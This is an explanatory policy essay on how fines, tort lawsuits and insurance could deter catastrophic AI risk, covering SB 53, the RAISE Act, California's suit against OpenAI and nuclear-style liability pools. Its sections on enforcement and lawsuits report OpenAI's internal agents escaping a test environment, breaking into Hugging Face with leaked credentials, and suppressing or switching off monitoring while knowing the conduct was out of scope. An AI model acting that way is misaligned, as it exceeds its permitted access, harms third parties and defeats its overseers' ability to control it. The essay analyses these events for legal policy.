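A fine is often only part of what a company loses. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misstating their finances. They estimated that damage to the companies' reputations, through lost sales and more expensive financing, cost more than 7.5 times as much as all legal penalties combined. If the same ratio held for AI, a $1 million fine would cost a developer around $8.5 million in all. That is still far below $50 million, but penalties in the tens of millions might begin to deter.

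The ratio probably does not hold for AI. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluters' share prices fell by about as much as their legal penalties would explain, with almost no further loss from reputation. The likely reason is that accounting fraud hurts the investors and business partners whose trust the company needs, while pollution mostly hurts other people. Catastrophic AI risks look more like pollution, since they fall mostly on people who are not the developer's customers. An incident such as the Hugging Face attack may be different, because business customers worry about agents that break into other companies' systems.

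### When a fine becomes a price

Small fines can even make behaviour worse. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at the six centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late at the higher rate until the study ended three weeks later.

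Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty about keeping the teachers waiting once they were paying for it. Or they may not have known what would happen to parents who were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was mild. The second explanation is more worrying for AI. Before SB 53, a developer that broke a published safety promise might have feared a public outcry or a harsh new law. Now it can know that the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

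The experiment is limited as evidence about AI companies because it involved ten day-care centres, a $3 fine and parents who knew the teachers personally. A fine of 1,000 shekels would surely have made most parents arrive on time, so the study is evidence against small fines, not fines in general. Besides setting fines, SB 53 makes it illegal to break a safety framework. Employees who report violations therefore have legal protection, and the Attorney General has a reason to open an investigation that may uncover other problems.

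### Vague rules and fines that are too large

When a rule is clear, lawmakers can make the fine for breaking it huge to avoid setting it too low to deter violations. A developer can always publish its framework on time, so even a billion-dollar fine for failing to do so would not stop it from doing anything useful.

A vague rule is different because even a careful developer can lose in court. Under the original RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky models, experts could have disagreed in good faith about which models it covered. Suppose a developer believes its model is safe but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a regulator or court will wrongly decide otherwise. With a maximum fine of $30 million, the expected cost of that mistake is $1.5 million. With a fine of 3 percent of revenue, it is $75 million for the company in the earlier example, which may then shelve a useful, safe model.

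Mistakes of this kind also weaken deterrence, because a company's incentive to comply depends on how much complying lowers its chance of a fine. If that chance is 20 percent when it breaks the rule and 5 percent when it complies, the fine in the example has to exceed $333 million instead of $250 million. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that uncertainty can lead some companies to take excessive care to stay well within the rules, and others to take too little because extra care barely lowers their chance of punishment.

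Much larger fines under SB 53 would give developers even more reason to keep their frameworks vague, so such fines make sense only with a minimum standard that developers can't change. Requiring fault, as Article 101 of the EU AI Act does, also helps because it gives a company that took reasonable care a defence if its judgement turns out to be wrong.

In Becker's analysis, the expected fine should match the harm, so that it deters only breaches that harm others more than they benefit the offender. That is sensible for parking but much less so for catastrophic risks. Nobody can reliably estimate the expected harm from skipping a bioweapons safety test, and most people would not want a developer to skip one just because skipping it would be very profitable.

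### Enforcement so far

SB 53 has a short enforcement record. White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* on 8 December that the California Attorney General's office was still monitoring developers' compliance with the law. White mentions the lawsuit against OpenAI but no penalty under SB 53. That suit relies on older laws, probably in part because they allow the state to seek court orders and the company's profits as well as fines. According to Mowshowitz, the Attorney General is formally sponsoring AB 1, which suggests that he wants stronger tools than SB 53 gives him.

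*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack. The company also complained that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If that is true, the other laboratories have so far faced little chance of punishment, although the case has probably made them more nervous.

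The suit may also discourage openness. The Attorney General's evidence includes OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Using a company's publications against it is fair if the company misled the public, but other developers may conclude that they should publish less about their failures.

New York cannot fine anyone under the RAISE Act until January, but it is already preparing to carry out the act. On 10 November the state opened a registration portal for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), will administer the act and review companies' safety frameworks with help from a research centre at the state university in Binghamton. The centre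 has $55 million in donations and capital funding and will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. A spokesperson declined to say what action the state would take against companies that fail to register.

The most promising part of New York's system may be that large developers must each pay a share of its running costs. This gives the office a source of money for the work that raises p, even when the state budget is tight. New York's fines are still far too small to deter the developer in the example, so better detection will matter mainly for duties that cost less to meet and for any other consequences of being caught.

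The Commission began using its powers within a month of receiving them. Mills reports that on 1 September 2026 it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and copyright. A company that ignores a formal request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3 percent of its revenue, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's main duties. This gives companies a strong reason to answer honestly, and the Commission can fine a company for lying about a model without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

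Actual fines will probably take much longer. Before fining a company, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Under the Digital Services Act, a European law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

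## Lawsuits over harm

Fines go to the state, so they don't compensate people a model has injured. Those people usually have to sue under tort law, which requires those who wrongfully harm others to pay for the harm. Tort law is much older than any AI statute. It has no computing threshold, so it applies to small developers as well as large ones. It also gives companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them.

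### The parts of a claim

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's hacking test and shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital has to postpone an urgent operation, and the patient suffers permanent damage. To win compensation for negligence, the patient first has to show that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care. This is usually easy in California, where almost everyone owes that duty to people their actions might physically injure. She then has to show that the developer breached the duty by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been.

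To prove causation, the patient must show that she would have escaped injury if the developer had been careful, and that her injury was a foreseeable kind of result. She must also have suffered a type of damage that the law compensates. If she proves that all of this is more likely than not, the court orders a remedy, usually money to make up for her losses. Punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish, generally require malice or something close to it.

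Other legal theories drop or replace some of these parts.

| | Must the developer have been careless? | What else the plaintiff must show | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | yes | the carelessness caused a compensable injury | compensation |
| **Product liability** | not in principle | a defect in a product caused the injury | compensation |
| **Strict liability for dangerous activities** | no | the activity is abnormally dangerous and caused the injury | compensation |
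| **Public nuisance** | not always | a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public | an order to end the nuisance or pay for ending it |

### Negligence and the Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. The owner had left the barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

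B < P × L

Suppose a stronger test environment would cost the developer $2 million and cut the chance of a harmful escape from 6 percent to 1 percent. If an escape would do $100 million of harm, the precaution prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so skipping it is negligent. A second layer of protection also costs $2 million but only cuts the chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, preventing an expected loss of $500,000. The developer may therefore skip it without being negligent, and if an agent then escapes, the injured patient gets no compensation.

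The formula is much less useful for catastrophes. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and the accident it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. If the precaution removes a risk of one in 10,000, it is worth $100 million and the developer must take it. If the risk is one in a million, the precaution is worth only $1 million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than this factor of 100, and a jury has no good way to decide between them.

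Juries usually ask what a careful company would have done rather than calculating anything. The industry's usual practice is evidence of that, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios, even though few of their competitors carried them. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its rivals are equally careless.

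A company's own safety rules are also evidence of the care it should have taken. If a developer skips an outside test that its published framework calls for before release, and someone gets hurt, the victim's lawyers will show the jury the framework. Disclosure laws therefore help private plaintiffs as well as the Attorney General, but they also give company lawyers another reason to keep frameworks vague.

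The damage requirement excludes much of the harm AI is likely to do. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local shops lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the shops could not recover purely financial losses under negligence law. If an escaped agent took down a large cloud provider, thousands of businesses could lose sales without injury or property damage, and most probably could not recover their losses either. The developer's expected liability would then be far smaller than the harm. Hacking statutes fill part of the gap by letting the owner of a computer sue whoever broke into it.

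### Many hands and misuse

A model may pass from its developer to a company that adapts it, then to an app maker, and then to a user, and each can blame the others for harm. Courts can hold several defendants liable for one injury and divide the damages among them, but the victim still has to find out who did what. The Hugging Face attack involved several parties even though OpenAI was running its own model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in a software tool called Artifactory, then used leaked Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI could try to shift some of the blame to whoever was responsible for the flaw and the leak.

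Lawsuits over deliberate misuse are harder still to win, because American courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime. In 2001, for example, New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The victims of a biological attack would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the misuse and that the attacker would have failed without the model's help. The developer would reply that the same information was in textbooks. The victims could rebut that with the developer's own risk assessment if it showed that the model gave novices serious help with weapons.

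Two cases about shootings test how much a developer must know before it has a duty to act. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by telling the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. If the province can prove that OpenAI knew of a specific threat, the province will have a much better argument for a duty to warn.

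Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

### Is a chatbot a product?

A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Many states require victims of a design defect to describe a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. California law is more favorable to victims. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

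These tests assume that somebody can identify the faulty part. According to the National Law Review, people usually cannot trace a language model's answer to a particular piece of programming, and developers may argue that the standard analysis does not fit. This seems a bigger problem for claims about why a model behaved as it did than for claims about missing safeguards. A jury can understand that an age check, a warning or a filter was missing without knowing how the model works internally.

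Product liability also traditionally covers physical goods rather than services or ideas, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". Courts have disagreed about whether social media, the closest comparison, counts as a product. A separate article in the National Law Review contrasts two California decisions from 2023. A state judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because the platform was more like a service, while a federal judge considered each disputed feature of several platforms separately.

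The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his mother's product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge was also not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* describes this as the only court to have considered the speech question. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either point, and other courts are free to disagree.

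The next answers may come from California. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine blame ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They plead defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence, so the negligence claims could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is a service. A judge has since grouped their case with similar ones under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Despite the title, the order concerns how the courts will manage the cases and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

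Product liability would have been little use to Hugging Face. The models that attacked it were internal ones that OpenAI had not sold to anyone, and Hugging Face suffered no physical injury.

### Dangerous activities

Someone who uses explosives pays for the damage even after taking every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a serious risk of physical harm that reasonable care can't remove. If courts applied the rule to AI, a victim would not have to show which precaution the developer missed. This would matter a great deal because in some AI accidents no known precaution would have worked.

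Courts have kept the category small, and a developer would argue that AI is now an everyday technology. But the more relevant activity is training and testing frontier models, which only a few companies do. Whether the danger remains despite reasonable care is a harder question, and some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. His estimate is a forecast about the technology's future, so it proves little about the danger of any particular model today.

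### Public nuisance

Public nuisance law was first used against blocked roads and foul smells. It lets a government act against a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, without having to trace the harm to each victim. This avoids the worst problems of causation and financial loss, but judges disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies.

In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies eventually settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. The California decision favours a state that sues an AI company in California, particularly if the state can prove that the company knew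 about the danger.

### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state mainly argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards it uses in its public models and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state still has to prove all of its allegations.

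The state relies on two legal theories. The first is based on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state argues that OpenAI's testing was unfair and that its assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled the public. The second is public nuisance. Boone reports that Bonta considers OpenAI a nuisance because its practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

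The claim about misleading statements is probably the more likely of the two to succeed. The state has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone lost money by believing them. It can compare each assurance with records of what happened. OpenAI may reply that some of the assurances were too general to be false, or that they accurately described safeguards that later failed.

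The nuisance claim is newer and less certain. It fits OpenAI's conduct better than the sale of lead paint or opioids, because OpenAI was running the tests itself. But most of the public harm has not happened yet. The complaint describes several intrusions, including one into a foreign government's health database, and infers from them that anything connected to the internet could be at risk. A judge might accept that these intrusions justify better safeguards at OpenAI, but not that they interfere with a right shared by the whole public.

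The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53 by name, but they allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That failure would also violate SB 53 if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. Not relying directly on SB 53 helps the state because it does not have to settle whether the attack was a critical safety incident, and it can ask for orders that SB 53 does not expressly provide.

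Besides fines and the surrender of profits, the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title page lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Hugging Face would therefore receive no damages for its losses in this case. The profits may be hard to calculate, since an internal test earns nothing by itself. The state would have to show how much OpenAI gained from testing faster or more cheaply than it should have.

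OpenAI maintains that most of the incidents it identified were minor and had little or no effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The day after the filing, the article found no reported ruling or court response. OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out over an industry-wide problem is a fair complaint about enforcement, but a weak legal defence for the reason Hand gave in the tugboat case. Its argument about severity is better, because if OpenAI can show that nearly all the escapes were trivial, the state will find it harder to portray them as a threat to the public.

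The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. The lawsuit should help settle this, because each side can now demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish either side for refusing.

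### Nonprofits as plaintiffs

Private groups had already gone to court over the same attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that OpenAI had broken California's computer crime law. LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

The facts alleged in LASST help to show carelessness. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 10 July. Under the Hand formula, the burden of one obvious precaution was a longer pause in testing, and OpenAI had just received a warning that the probability of an escape was high.

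However, the computer crime law covers only someone who "knowingly" gets into a computer without permission, so carelessness is not enough. OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in until later. LASST points to written reasoning in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". A company is normally treated as knowing what its employees know, but whether its software's reasoning also counts as its knowledge is a new question. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it does not clearly make their reasoning count as OpenAI's knowledge.

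LASST must also show that it was injured itself. It argues that its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the attack to regulators and the public instead of doing other work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face had not, which he attributed to "structural reasons". He may have meant that a platform that serves AI developers is reluctant to sue one of the largest. If so, private liability could fail even when the victim knows who caused the harm.

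In November four other nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, brought a much broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies can't control their systems and "must be stopped". Judges may well see that as a policy decision for legislators. According to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay by a plaintiff in Hawaii, OpenAI made this argument in response to his suit, calling the regulation of AI a "political question". The argument has some force against a request to halt an industry, but very little against an injured person's claim for compensation, which courts routinely decide.

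### Chatbot suits by the states

Most of the other government cases concern conversations with chatbots. Kentucky sued Character Technologies early in 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes as the first state lawsuit against an AI chatbot. Kentucky accuses the company of exposing children to harm and relies mainly on consumer protection and privacy law. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over similar harms to children, dangerous medical advice, and conversations that allegedly encouraged paranoia, suicide or violence.

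Florida's case, filed on 1 June, is especially ambitious. The National Law Review (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, and notes that Florida wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal claims can deter even executives who expect to leave before their company has to pay. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, as well as damages. In September Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, a request that goes well beyond chatbot safety.

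These cases matter for catastrophic risk mainly because they will settle basic points of law. A ruling that a model is a product, or that a developer must act on a user's threats, would also apply to more dangerous uses. The evidence in these cases is easier to interpret, too, because a court can read a chatbot conversation, while reconstructing how hundreds of agents planned an attack takes months of expert work.

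### New liability laws

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

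To address the problem of opaque systems, the directive lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the victim makes a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must presume the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A victim can also benefit from a presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that a defect probably existed. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

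The directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hacked company has to rely on other law. A model in internal testing is not on the market, so the directive would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Companies also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes it. That defence could be very valuable to frontier AI companies, because researchers often can't explain what a model does.

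In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of these gaps by making fault-based claims easier, including claims by companies. In some cases, a court could have presumed that a developer's carelessness caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the different rules of 27 countries.

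Proposals in Congress would either expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from certain suits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish specified information about them and have not been reckless. Trading legal protection for disclosure is sensible where a trained person checks the output and can answer for mistakes, but it does little to address loss of control.

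### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, makes the most developed case for relying on liability. A regulator has to know which precautions work before it can require them, but a developer that pays for all the harm it causes has to look for them itself. Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that strict liability applies. Under negligence law, he argues, a developer's liability would depend mostly on whether it had used the known precautions. Strict liability would also make the developer consider whether to release the model at all and whether to spend more on inventing better safeguards.

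Compensation can't deter the worst accidents, because no developer could pay for them. Weil proposes charging for those risks early, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Suppose a developer's practices create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the company could pay at most $50 billion, its expected liability is only $5 million a year, so it can ignore the other $95 million. If the same practices cause a near miss in one year out of ten, punitive damages of $950 million for each near miss would make up the difference.

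This would change the financial consequences of an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, where the direct damage was small but the behaviour was alarming. The sum awarded would depend on how closely the near miss was connected with the larger danger. A court could learn almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe from a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it might learn a good deal from an agent that hides from its monitors while breaking into other computers.

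Weil's plan needs new legislation or a large change in doctrine, because American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the near miss in the example did $5 million of damage, the ratio would be 190 to 1. The Court has sometimes allowed a high ratio by considering the harm that might have happened, but it has also barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case, and most victims of a hypothetical catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature could avoid some of these limits by charging a fee or fine for near misses instead of relying on lawsuits.

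A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and an error by a factor of ten would change the award by about the same factor. Weil can fairly reply that compensation alone sets the price of the uncovered risk at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. But large awards for near misses would give companies a strong reason to hide such incidents. The proposal therefore needs strict reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, and it would do little to prevent a disaster that came without warning.

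### How much can lawsuits do?

Lawsuits are slow. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court did not settle the punitive damages until 2008, when it set them at about $500 million, a tenth of what the jury had awarded in 1994. A reduction that large also shows why companies find liability hard to predict. And damages awarded after a catastrophe would do little for the people it killed.

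The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful before any accident happens, if the company expects to be sued, to lose and to be able to pay. These conditions may often hold for moderate harms, but are much less likely to hold for an engineered pandemic, where investigators might never connect the attack with a particular model.

Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change what AI companies do. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raines sued in August 2025. Character.AI, which was facing several suits, said in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both companies were also under pressure from journalists, parents and regulators, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. Both changes responded to harms that had already happened and that the public could easily understand.

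Research on doctors suggests that the threat of lawsuits can change behaviour without improving safety. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the US military's health system, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals. Their families could, and so could active-duty patients treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on inpatient care by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

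AI developers could react in the same way, by adding warnings and refusals that look good in court without reducing the serious risks. But liability has more room to improve safety in frontier AI than in medicine, because a developer can invent new safeguards and decide how fast to proceed, while a doctor usually chooses among treatments that others have already tested. This holds only if the developer believes it will have to pay.

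## Insurance and the ability to pay

A developer that expects its victims to sue and win may still take too little care, because a court can't collect more than the company has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person would lose $30,000 whether the judgment was for $30,000 or $100,000, so the other $70,000 doesn't affect how careful they are.

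The gap can be much wider for frontier AI. In the earlier example of a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A company with $100 billion to lose faces an expected cost of only $10 million a year, so liability alone gives it reason to spend at most a tenth of what the risk warrants. It may also pursue projects that it would drop if it had to bear their full cost.

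Shavell also shows that the problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a precaution costs $7 million a year and halves the risk in the example. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, but under strict liability it reduces the company's expected liability by only $5 million, so the company skips it. Under negligence, if courts require nothing more, taking the precaution frees the company from liability altogether. That saves it $10 million, so it takes the precaution. This is a reason not to rely on strict liability alone for catastrophes, although negligence also fails once the necessary precautions cost more than $10 million.

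Such a company also has little reason to insure itself voluntarily, because full cover would cost at least $100 million a year and save it an expected loss of $10 million. The rest of the premium would protect only the victims.

### How much developers have to lose

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money from investors, but many start-ups could not.

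These estimates were soon out of date. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. At that valuation, Anthropic could in theory pay for the trillion-dollar disaster in the example. But a share price reflects the profits investors expect, and a company that had just caused a catastrophe might have to withdraw its models and would lose many of its customers. Much of its value would disappear just when victims needed compensation. Some disasters would also be too large for any company to pay for. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

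Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. Executives rarely stay long enough to answer for very unlikely accidents, founders tend to be overconfident, and every company fears falling behind its rivals. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. If Trout is right, insurance will improve safety mainly when insurers demand precautions.

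### Ways to put more money at stake

The table shows how four proposed fixes would apply to the company with $100 billion to lose. The sizes of the policy, the reserve and the pool are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Money available after a $1 trillion disaster | What gives the developer a new reason to take care |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability alone** | $100 billion | nothing |
| **Compulsory insurance of $20 billion** | $120 billion | the insurer's premiums and conditions |
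| **Proof of $20 billion in funds** | $100 billion | nothing, since it already has the money |
| **A pool of six developers, each pledging $10 billion** | $150 billion | pressure from five rivals |
| **A government backstop for everything above $100 billion** | $1 trillion | a yearly charge, if it rises with the risk |

How well compulsory insurance works depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and lower the premium for each one. If the insurer can't observe them, the company takes no care, because the insurer pays for every accident. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The utility might skip extra inspections or better staff training if neither affected its premium. AI developers' most important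 precautions, such as careful monitoring of internal tests, are just as hard for an outsider to observe.

Insurers also can't supply nearly enough cover. Even a $20 billion policy would raise the expected cost in the example from $10 million to only $12 million a year. According to Trout, American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus funds, and that money has to support all their other policies too.

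Requiring developers to prove they have funds keeps their own money at risk, so it doesn't make them careless the way insurance might. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that requiring either funds or insurance can keep out companies with few assets even when their activity is worthwhile. A $20 billion reserve requirement would exclude most start-ups, while Google could already meet it.

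An insurance pool makes each developer help pay for the others' accidents, so developers have a reason to watch one another. They also know far more about good safety work than an ordinary insurer does. However, a disaster at one developer could scare customers and investors away from all of them, which would weaken the pool when it had to pay.

A backstop can cover the whole loss, but it improves safety only if the developer pays for it in advance. The fair charge for the uncovered $900 billion in the example is $90 million a year, which would bring the developer's expected cost up to the full $100 million. Somebody would have to estimate the risk and lower the charge when the developer reduced that risk. A free backstop is a promise of a bailout. Congress created the federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 to keep cover available. It charges insurers nothing in advance and does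 little to reward precautions.

### The Price-Anderson Act

US nuclear liability law combines several of these fixes. In the 1950s, utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not supply it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to carry insurance and capped their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers of coverage for an accident at a large reactor.

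| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Primary insurance** | the site's insurers | $500 million |
| **Industry pool** | the owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15.0 billion |
| **Surcharge** | the same owners, up to 5 percent more | about $750 million |
| **Above the cap of about $16.3 billion** | whoever Congress decides | no fixed amount |

Reactor owners take on all liability to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also waive most of their legal defences. The primary cover is cheap, averaging about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and each year they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor,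 so collecting the full amount would take over six years.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has exhausted the primary layer, so nobody knows how well the pool would work. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

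Critics call that cap a subsidy, because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents and makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. The Congressional Budget Office defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap, which was then about $10 billion. It estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. That estimate depends on how likely a very large accident is, and there have been too few accidents to establish that. Supporters of the cap say that victims get fast, certain compensation in return.

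The objection is stronger for AI. A utility in the 1950s could not have paid for a major accident anyway, so the cap took little from victims, but a $16 billion cap would cut the $100 billion developer's expected cost from $10 million a year to $1.6 million. Trout's earlier proposal, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for critical AI accidents, with compulsory insurance and a cap well above what they could be expected to pay. For the largest companies, that cap would now have to be in the trillions of dollars.

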